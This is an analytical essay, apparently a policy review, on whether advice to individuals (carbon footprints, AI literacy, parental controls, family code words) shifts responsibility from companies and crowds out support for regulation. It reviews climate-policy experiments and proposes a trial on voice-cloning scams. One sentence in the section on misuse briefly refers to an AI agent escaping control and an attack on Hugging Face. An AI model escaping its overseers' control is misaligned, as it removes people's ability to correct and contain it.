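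Whether the ad delayed any laws is much less clear. Michigan legislators tried to ban throwaway containers in 1966 and 1967. They failed after the bottling industry spread fears about the state's economy, according to the University of Michigan. That was ordinary lobbying, years before the ad. Oregon passed its deposit law in 1971, the year the ad came out, despite objections from bottlers, unions and supermarkets (Bacon, 2005, *Oregon's Bottle Bill*). Voters in Michigan and Maine approved deposit laws in 1976. The ad may still have reduced support for such laws elsewhere, but it ran nationwide, so there is no unexposed group of states to compare with the rest.

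### The carbon footprint

In *Are You a Climate Culprit?*, Clayton writes that two academics, William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel, created the "ecological footprint" in the early 1990s to compare what people use with what nature can regenerate. The advertising agency of the oil company BP later proposed a carbon calculator for individuals, as part of a campaign to present BP as moving "beyond petroleum". Nearly 300,000 people completed the calculator in 2004. Loewenstein gives a simpler account, telling Bittel that BP came up with the carbon footprint.

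In its 2004 ad *What on earth is a carbon footprint?*, BP wrote that everyone in the world had a footprint, and mentioned laundry and driving children to school. It also invited readers to see how BP was reducing its own footprint. BP therefore didn't put all the responsibility on its customers, although an oil company's own operations produce only a small part of the emissions from the oil it sells.

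BP's motive is harder to establish, but the available evidence suggests that it wanted a greener reputation. Someone who worked on the campaign told Clayton that the aim was to get people talking about how BP was confronting climate change. BP says it has no documents or staff that could explain why it ran the campaign. Wackernagel thinks BP craftily used his research to avoid blame. He may be right, but his explanation is more complicated and the evidence for it is weaker.

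Online searches for "carbon footprint" rose during the campaign, so BP probably helped to popularise the idea. That doesn't show that governments would have acted sooner without the campaign. Clayton also cites a statistic that 108 fossil fuel and cement producers release nearly 70% of carbon emissions. This doesn't settle who should act, because the figure counts fuel that customers burn, such as the petrol in a family's car, towards the producers' totals.

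### Better evidence of motive

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes compared 76 newspaper advertorials by ExxonMobil and its predecessors with 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. The advertorials focused more on consumers' demand for energy and what individuals could do, while the other documents more often named fossil fuels as the cause of warming. This is stronger evidence than a slogan because it shows a difference between what the company told the public and what it wrote elsewhere. ExxonMobil disputes the study and calls it part of a coordinated legal campaign, according to Scientific American's *Exxon Mobil’s Messaging Shifted Blame for Warming to Consumers*.

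The clearest document is an email in which Richard Sackler of Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, wrote that the company had to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible". Chater and Loewenstein add that Purdue was lobbying against limits on prescriptions at the same time, and that Germany resisted the company's efforts and largely avoided the epidemic. Germany differs from the United States in many other ways, but the opioid case provides some evidence for all four steps.

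### Energy per question

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, or what an oven uses in a little over a second. At that rate, someone who asks ten questions a day uses as much electricity in a year as an oven does in a little over an hour. Altman was hardly blaming users, since anyone who does this calculation will conclude that their own questions don't matter.

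Maitra and colleagues argue that figures per query make energy look like the user's responsibility, but Altman's figure seems to make it nobody's. It leaves out the electricity used to train the model, and it doesn't help a town decide whether its grid can support a new data centre. Users also don't control most of what determines the total, such as the size of the model and where its electricity comes from. If OpenAI cut the energy used for every answer by 10%, it would save as much as persuading all its users to drop one question in ten.

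One of Maitra and colleagues' examples is weak. They write that Altman called politeness to chatbots a waste of money and computing power, but when someone wondered how much "please" and "thank you" cost OpenAI, he posted "tens of millions of dollars well spent".

Some energy use depends on the customer. Making a video takes far more electricity than answering a short question, and a company that runs thousands of agents overnight can choose to use less. Energy labels could help such a company compare products, but they would help households much less. They are also no substitute for the measures Maitra and colleagues prefer, such as disclosure by companies, cleaner data centres and stronger regulation.

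### AI literacy

Under its chat window, OpenAI prints the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning is true and worth giving, but it leaves the checking to users. Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Checking ten important answers a day, at five minutes each, would take 50 minutes. Few people will do that, particularly when the chatbot sounds confident.

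Financial education is a discouraging precedent for promoting AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it safely. Chater and Loewenstein quote law professor Lauren Willis, who wrote in 2008 that American regulators let firms sell very complicated products as long as they disclosed the terms. When customers couldn't understand the terms, policymakers prescribed financial education. Willis thought it did little good and led people to blame customers for their losses and ask less of regulators.

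AI could be even harder to teach than personal finance, because a company can change how its chatbot behaves with an update, while a bank can't rewrite a fixed-rate loan overnight. Some skills may not be teachable at all. For example, brief training didn't make listeners better at telling artificial speech from real speech.

Still, people need protection before laws are in place. The California mother who paid scammers after hearing what sounded like her daughter's voice would have kept her money if she had known to call back first. A school can teach that in an afternoon, and doing so doesn't excuse the company that supplied the voice-cloning tool. Organisations can also have a duty to teach AI literacy. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act required companies that supply or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough, and it also set rules for the products. The criticism that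 literacy shifts responsibility onto individuals is much stronger against a government that offers lessons and no product rules.

In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues make a similar complaint about consent. European data law lets a company collect someone's data if she agrees, although she can rarely know what an AI system will do with it. They go too far in saying that the AI Act has no framework for assessing systemic risks, because the Act requires suppliers of the most capable models to assess them. They also want an openly anti-capitalist AI policy, but someone who rejects that can accept their point about consent.

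### Retraining

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House proposed funding rapid retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and removing federal rules that hinder AI development. Under the plan, workers would be expected to adapt to AI while the companies that make it would face fewer rules. But publicly funded retraining is partly a structural measure, because taxpayers share the cost instead of each worker paying for her own course.

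Whether retraining is a fair answer to job losses depends on how many jobs there are. Suppose AI eliminates 100 jobs in a town and creates 40 that need new skills. If all 100 workers retrain, 60 will still have no job, however hard they study. They need unemployment pay, new employers, or a slower introduction of AI. If the town instead has 100 vacancies that nobody has the skills to fill, retraining is what it needs. Focus groups have found that people see retraining as their own duty, so a worker may blame herself even when there are too few jobs.

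### Misuse and dependence

In 2025 Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". Adults have good reason to want that freedom, but Maitra and colleagues point out that when someone misuses the tool, people will probably blame the user rather than inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI did blame a user in a court filing that November. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, had sued the company. OpenAI denied causing his death and pointed to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, among other things. Defendants usually raise every defence they can, and OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. By the time of the filing, the company had introduced parental controls. But any company with a product this popular can expect some teenagers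 to break its terms of use, so it has to design the product with them in mind.

Companies that sell AI companions rely on warnings too. Character.ai reminds users that they aren't talking to a real person, and Replika warns that its AI isn't equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use products that are misleading enough to need such warnings. Replika had no effective age check when they wrote. Warnings are also a weak defence against dependence if the company giving them designs its chatbot to keep people talking.

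Other harms do depend on the user. Courts have penalised lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented, and Maitra and colleagues agree with the courts, since checking sources is part of a lawyer's job. A fraudster who clones a voice is guilty whatever the cloning company did. Other parties can still share the blame. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, both the consultant behind them and the phone company that carried them had to pay.

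The critique applies least to loss of control. Hardly anyone tells households that it's their job to stop an AI agent from escaping, and after the attack on Hugging Face, most people blamed OpenAI.

### Sharing responsibility unequally

Courts and regulators decide who did something wrong and who should pay for it. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) argues that this is necessary but too narrow for harms that many people contribute to without breaking any rule. It draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about clothes made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt hasn't wronged a particular worker the way an abusive manager has. But the shopper, the retailer, the factory owner and the government all help keep the system going, so Young concludes that they share a responsibility to change it.

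This responsibility is mainly about what people do next rather than who is to blame. How much someone has to do, and what, depends on their position and power. Even exploited workers have some responsibility, because they know the conditions best and have the most reason to change them, though they often need help from people with more power.

Buddeberg finds similar conditions among the people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI systems, often on very short contracts and for very low pay. Few users know about this work. Avoiding AI is much harder than not buying a shirt one doesn't need, so telling people not to use it isn't realistic. Buddeberg instead assigns people responsibilities as users and as citizens, who can press for better rules.

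The company behind a companion app could redesign it for every user, a regulator could require age checks, and a parent could set limits for one child. If the parent fails, the company still has to do its part. Dividing up a fixed amount of blame can obscure this, because any blame given to the parent may seem to reduce the company's share.

The weakness of Young's approach is that it sets no point at which someone has done enough. A powerful company could also excuse itself by saying that everyone is responsible, which is roughly what critics accuse BP of doing with its footprint ads. One way to guard against this is to ask what the most powerful party has promised to do and whether outsiders can check that it follows through.

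### Which personal actions does the critique fit?

The critique that responsibility is being moved onto individuals is weak against most self-protection advice. Calling a relative back on a known number takes little effort, and people can do it without believing that scams are the victim's fault. The critique is stronger when the advice comes from a company that could remove the danger itself, for example if a chatbot maker urged parents to be vigilant but wouldn't check users' ages.

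The objection that responsibility is being moved onto individuals fits consumer choice best. Someone who tries to reduce AI's energy use by asking it fewer questions is acting as a customer, and customers have very little power individually. Companies can lobby over the rules that apply to everyone. Chater and Loewenstein point out that a concentrated industry largely escapes the collective action problem that holds individuals back, because its companies gain enough from favourable rules to pay for lobbyists. An organised boycott with a clear demand is less open to the objection, and Maitra and colleagues themselves defend collective refusal to use AI.

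The critique mostly doesn't apply to civic action, because civic action seeks structural change. The people who voted for deposit laws in Michigan and Maine acted as individuals, but they changed the rules for bottles sold throughout their states. Dismissing a letter to a legislator as "individual action" confuses who is acting with what they want to change. Campaigners can still put too much responsibility on their supporters. If they tell supporters that preventing a catastrophe is up to them, and Congress then does nothing, the supporters may blame themselves for writing too few letters when the fault lies with Congress.

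People can take individual measures and also support structural ones, although experiments have tested whether individual measures reduce that support. Clayton reports that Sean Anderson, an environmental scientist, hopes people who use carbon calculators will spend at least twice as much time supporting climate policies and the lawmakers behind them. By the same rule, a parent who spends half an hour on a chatbot's safety settings would spend at least an hour asking her representative why the safer settings weren't the default.

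## Does individual action weaken support for structural measures?

A parent who adjusts a chatbot's safety settings may feel that she has dealt with the problem and never write to her representative. If many parents did the same, advice to adjust these settings could protect their children but also make a law less likely. This would be crowding out, a fall in support for one measure caused by the offer or adoption of another. Researchers have mostly looked for crowding out in climate policy, and they use the broader term "spillover" for any effect, good or bad, that one action has on another.

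### Why support might fall or rise

One possible cause is false hope in a cheap fix. If parental controls seem likely to solve the problem, a parent has less reason to accept a law that makes chatbots more expensive, even if she never uses the controls.

A parent has to remember doing something to feel that she has done her share. Limited attention may also weaken support for structural measures. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that individual and systemic solutions are compatible in principle but compete for the limited attention of the public and policymakers. A parent who reads ten articles about settings and none about legislation may never think of a law, even if she would like one. Telling her how little the settings achieve might correct false hope, but it wouldn't inform her that a bill exists.

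Personal action could also build support. Someone who changes the settings may start to see herself as a person who takes AI risk seriously, and so become more willing to write a letter. Her friends may notice and decide that worrying about AI is normal. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, point out that people often underestimate how willing others are to act on climate change, a mistake that visible action could correct.

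But correcting that mistake may not achieve much. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* describes a study in which people learned that public support for climate action was higher than they had thought. They still knew this two weeks later, but their own policy preferences and intentions hadn't changed.

Contact with organisers seems more promising, because it can lead people who are already concerned to act, without changing anyone's mind. A parent might meet someone collecting signatures at a school workshop on chatbots, but not while changing the settings at home. Online experiments provide little evidence about this, since participants usually take part alone.

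### A carbon tax and a cheaper alternative

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from six experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published in 2019. In Study 1A, 201 online participants read about a $40 tax on each ton of carbon emissions and a green-energy default, under which power companies would put households on a renewable plan unless they opted out. Participants rated how effective and how painful each policy would be, then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only choose whether to enact the tax, while the others could enact the tax, the default, both or neither.

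When the tax was the only option, 70.3% of participants enacted it. When the default was also available, 55% enacted the tax, either alone or with the default, and 77% enacted the default. At least 32% must therefore have enacted both (55 + 77 − 100). That is more than half of those who enacted the tax, so most people who still wanted the tax saw no conflict between the two policies.

The later experiments varied the description of the tax, the type of default, the order of the choices and the kind of participant.

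| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, ordinary description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, costs to households spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2, green-energy default | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 2, retirement savings default | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% |
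| 3B, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Taken alone, either fall in Study 1B, or the one in Study 4, could be due to chance. But support fell every time the two policies addressed the same problem, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. In Study 1B, spelling out the tax's costs lowered support by 26 percentage points, about three times as much as offering the default did.

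Study 2 rules out the explanation that people just dislike enacting two policies, because a default for retirement savings had no effect on support for a carbon tax. The effect also occurs outside climate policy. In Study 3A, support for expanding Social Security fell from 59% to 41% when participants first had the chance to enact a savings default. Expertise didn't prevent the effect either, since it also appeared among the graduates in Study 3B, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

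Study 4 tested whether information could remove the effect. Before choosing, some participants learned that the green-energy default would have only a small impact and that most emissions came from other sources. Of these, 72% supported the carbon tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the default first without this information. Another group learned that the government could use the carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% supported the carbon tax. Neither kind of information clearly changed support for the default.

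This fits the idea of false hope. Participants generally thought the default would cut pollution at least as much as the tax, though the researchers say the tax would cut it far more. But support also fell among people who knew the tax was more effective. For them, the default may have been a welcome excuse to avoid paying.

The choices were hypothetical, and nobody in the experiments took personal action to protect the climate. A government imposes a green-energy default on power companies, and the customer does nothing. The experiments therefore show that one policy can reduce support for another. The AI equivalent would be a minister offering default parental controls instead of a stricter law, rather than a parent changing the settings herself.

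### Reminders and lists of tips

Seth Werfel's study of household energy saving in Japan bears more directly on the worry that personal action weakens support for structural measures. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan began a national effort to save electricity. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people on whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them also got a checklist to mark the energy-saving things they did. Those who got the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax than those who did not.

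Werfel thinks the checklist made people feel that they had done enough. When about 200 people from the other half later filled one in, those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with a single, very easy action made no difference. Werfel's explanation is harder to apply to people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important, who were 15% less likely to support the tax even though they had only agreed with a statement. Perhaps the statement reminded them of their own recycling.

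Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar test in New Zealand with 1,846 owners of small rural properties (lifestyle blocks). Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, which lowered their support for climate policy, such as higher petrol and diesel prices, more than their support for pest control to protect biodiversity. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) adds that the effect was stronger among people who worried more. In Japan, the effect of the recycling question was also largest among people who said they cared most about the environment. These findings are awkward for AI campaigners because the people most likely to follow their advice are already worried.

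*Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (Goldwert, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also examined civic action. The researchers asked 3,895 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they could commit to 21 personal actions, such as flying less, and five collective ones, such as marching and voting for pro-climate candidates. Some participants then learned how the personal actions ranked by their effect on emissions, while others guessed each ranking before seeing the answer. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

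When everyone answered again, commitment to collective action had fallen by 0.9 points out of 100 in the control group, 2.1 among those who received the information and 2.7 among those who guessed first. Compared with the control group, the lessons lowered commitment by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

The effect is small, and the design of the lesson may explain it. The ranking left out voting and marching because the researchers had no good estimates of how much these reduce emissions. A participant could reasonably have concluded that voting and marching don't matter much. An AI safety leaflet that lists ten tips for the home but no laws to support might have the same effect, though its writers could easily add a law to the list.

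Ghasemi and colleagues varied the mix of individual and systemic climate solutions that people saw, and found no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on how much responsibility they assigned to the government. In the first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students each rated ten solutions. Some saw eight individual and two systemic solutions, some saw the reverse, and the rest saw five of each. The result was the same in a second experiment, where about 625 Australian adults either rated eight solutions of a single kind or took a science quiz.

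This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. If the groups in the second experiment were equal in size, each had about 208 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.27 standard deviations between two groups. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the green-energy experiments, but would usually miss one a third of that size. The first experiment had only about 100 people per group in each country, so it could easily have missed even the larger effect.

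Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest why Hagmann and colleagues got a different result in *Costly Distractions*. In that study, people who had read about individual solutions later held individuals more responsible and the government less so. But between reading and assigning responsibility, they had also been asked to think of their own solutions, and they may have imitated the ones they had just read.

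The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?* summarises three surveys of American adults, the largest with 2,461 people. Reminding people of their past climate actions made them feel more strongly that they had done enough, but it also strengthened their environmental identity. The reminders didn't make them less willing to act collectively. Their support for a carbon tax on companies increased, while their support for one on individuals didn't change.

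*Moderating spillover* reports that reflecting on personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that individuals rather than industry would bear the costs. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, support no longer fell, and even rose, when people thought about how their actions matched their values.

### When people actually do something

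Recalling an action is different from doing one, and people who choose to act differ from people who don't. Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin (2024) addressed both problems in *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, a series of studies with 10,670 Germans. They invited participants to sort up to 30 photographs of food, for no extra pay, to help build an app that estimates the carbon footprint of meals. Later in the same survey, most participants could sign a real petition asking the German parliament to make the car tax depend more on emissions.

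The researchers randomly split participants into two halves and made the sorting task easier to accept for one half by changing how prominent the buttons were. In the first study, about 50% did the task in the harder version and 89% in the easier one. The buttons had nothing to do with car taxes, so a difference in signatures between the halves should come from the extra people who did the task. With 1,000 people in each half, the easier version would lead 390 more to sort photographs. If sorting stopped one in ten of them from signing, that half would produce 39 fewer signatures.

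The researchers estimated that doing the task lowered the chance of signing by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of seven points to a rise of five. About 27% of people signed the environmental petition, so a moderate fall is still possible but a collapse is very unlikely. People who did the task were about three points more likely to sign than people who didn't, presumably because they cared more to begin with, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading.

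A longer study of everyday behaviour also found no crowding out. The study, described in *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either* (Lyne, 2026), followed almost 2,800 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People who took more personal action, such as recycling or cycling to work, were also more likely to sign petitions, demonstrate and support climate policies. But when someone did more of these things one year, their political engagement neither rose nor fell the next. Yearly surveys could miss a brief effect, though that would matter only if a vote or petition took place while the effect lasted. Omid Ghasemi led this study too, so it isn't fully independent of the experiments in Iran and Australia.

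Reviews of the wider research don't suggest a large fall in support either. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) concludes that crowding-out effects are often small. Köbrich León and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues that estimated a spillover effect of 0.17 standard deviations. If half of people would have taken a second action anyway, this effect would change the share by eight or nine percentage points. Raimi also cites a meta-analysis in which doing one green thing raised people's intention to do another much more when the two were very similar, such as buying efficient light bulbs and buying efficient appliances. These are mostly effects of one private action on another, so they don't show what happens to support for a law.

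### The dispute with Chater and Loewenstein

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein cited possible crowding out to support their argument about the i-frame and the s-frame, and several critics objected. The bluntest was Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*. Sunstein (2023) argues that no empirical evidence supports the claim that helping individuals makes systemic reform less likely. Chater and Loewenstein write in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* that Sunstein also dismissed their surveys as "unreliable non-evidence" and said he had never seen crowding out in government.

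Chater and Loewenstein reply that Sunstein relies on surveys too, and that other senior policymakers have told them of cases where the promise of a nudge weakened support for a bigger reform. They are right about the surveys, because a hypothetical choice is still evidence. But their conversations with policymakers are no better evidence than Sunstein's memories of the White House. Neither side is neutral, since Sunstein helped make nudges famous and Loewenstein helped run the green-energy experiments.

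Other critics, Zhao and Chen, cite a meta-analysis that found no systematic negative spillover between environmental behaviours, though positive spillover was also weak or absent. They add that after England introduced a charge for plastic bags, people became more supportive of other charges on plastic waste. Chater and Loewenstein answer that a charge is a structural measure, so the example doesn't show that individual measures help. The example may still encourage AI campaigners, since it suggests that a modest first law can make people more willing to support another.

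Hallsworth doubts that the distinction between individual and structural measures is clear enough to be useful. Chater and Loewenstein reply that whether a measure is individual or structural depends on whose behaviour is in question. For example, a ban on cigarette displays only discourages smokers, but shops must obey it. Similarly, households can opt out of the green-energy default, but power companies must comply with it.

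Cherry and Kallbekken (2023) accept that individual measures alone can't solve complex problems, but think they can make structural measures more feasible and effective, especially as part of one package. Chater and Loewenstein agree that the two can work together. They say they never meant that nudges always crowd out larger policies, and point out that accurate information removed the crowding-out effect in Study 4. They still worry that policymakers will adopt too many individual measures in the hope of avoiding harder decisions, and note that a researcher who spends a year testing nudges can't spend it on structural reform.

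This claim is easier to defend than the claim that people who recycle turn against carbon taxes. It is mostly about ministers and researchers, so surveys of the public can't refute it. If a minister answers every question about AI regulation by mentioning a digital literacy campaign, a law may be delayed even though public support for it never falls.

### What might carry over to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. Most concerned climate policy, and many measured support for a tax that would raise the price of petrol or heating. AI safety rules mostly put their direct costs on a few very large companies. The American surveys and *Moderating spillover* suggest that crowding out is less likely when industry pays. AI safety rules could lose that advantage if people came to expect them to make chatbots worse or delay medicines.

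Study 2 suggests that the two measures must also address the same problem for one to weaken support for the other. A family code word might weaken support for a law that makes phone companies block cloned voices, because both are about scams, but it would be unlikely to weaken support for a treaty on superintelligence. The risk is probably greater with parental controls and a child-safety law, because they address the same harm and the company that supplies the controls has a reason to present them as the solution.

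Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe don't reduce worry about present harms. They tested whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another, so their finding doesn't show whether individual action weakens support for structural measures.

Technical measures could reduce support for laws too. Climate scientists worry that hearing about geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, will make people less keen to cut emissions. Raimi reports that telling people that geoengineering can't solve climate change alone reduces or removes this effect. Chater and Loewenstein cite a survey in which people who learned about solar geoengineering became more supportive of a carbon tax, perhaps because such a drastic remedy made the problem seem more serious. News that an AI company was practising emergency shutdowns might likewise alarm people, though news of improved alignment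 training might reassure them.

Letters to legislators already ask for a structural measure, but someone who has written one may feel she has done enough when the campaign still needs her at a meeting next month. The experiments described here didn't test for that. The German study comes closest, but sorting photographs of food is very unlike writing to a politician.

Campaigners can reduce the risk without waiting for better evidence. Raimi advises climate groups to recommend specific actions that have a real effect, describe that effect accurately, and present the action and the related policy as steps towards the same goal. The reason given for an action can also matter, as appeals to protect the environment have sometimes raised support for climate policy and appeals to save money have sometimes lowered it. In a leaflet about code words, campaigners could explain that a code word protects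 one family, that scammers can still buy the cloning tools, and that a particular bill would restrict their sale.

### A trial that could test it

Voice-cloning scams would be a good case for a direct test on AI, because nearly everyone can take a precaution in a few minutes and a law could address the same harm. Researchers would recruit adults who don't yet have a family code word, give them the same short description of the scams, and randomly assign each person to one of five groups.

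| Group | What participants do next | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read about an unrelated subject | The starting point for the other groups |
| Information | Read how a code word works | Compared with control: whether hearing about a cheap fix lowers support |
| Action | Read the same page, then agree a code word with a relative | Compared with information: whether doing something adds to the effect |
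| Action with limits | Do the same, and read what a code word can't prevent | Compared with action: whether accurate information removes the effect |
| Letter | Write to their representative about a bill on voice cloning | Compared with control: whether one civic act leads to another or replaces it |

A week later, the researchers would invite all participants to contact their representative about a different measure, such as new duties for banks. The main outcome would be whether participants sent the message within a month, which the researchers could track through individual links because people may exaggerate what they have done. They would also ask whether participants felt they had done enough, how well they thought code words worked, and whether they supported rules for voice cloning and for frontier models. A drop in support for only the voice-cloning rules would match Study 2. Six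 months later, the researchers could check who had gone to a meeting or joined a campaign.

Some people assigned to the action groups won't agree on a code word. The researchers should still count them in those groups. Otherwise, the study would compare the most diligent participants with everybody else.

The trial would have to be large. If 10% of the control group sends the message, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8% would require about 3,200 people per group, or 16,000 in all. Detecting a fall to 9% would require about 13,500 per group. In Köbrich León and colleagues' simulations, even 1,250 people per group were too few to measure small spillover effects reliably.

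The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a fall in messages would matter. With 3,200 people per group, the margin of error on a comparison would be about 1.5 percentage points, so a result near zero would rule out a large fall but not a small one. If messages fell in the action group but not in the group that also read about the limits, campaigners could keep recommending code words and explain the limits too. If messages fell just as much among people who had only read about code words, the feeling of having done one's share would be a poor explanation.

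A campaign group could test this more cheaply on its own mailing list by sending a random half of its supporters a safety tip before the usual request to write to a politician. Its supporters aren't typical of the public, but they are the people whose letters it needs.

Neither trial would show whether governments use individual advice as an excuse to delay. Testing that would still require comparing similar governments, such as ones that did and didn't promote AI literacy.
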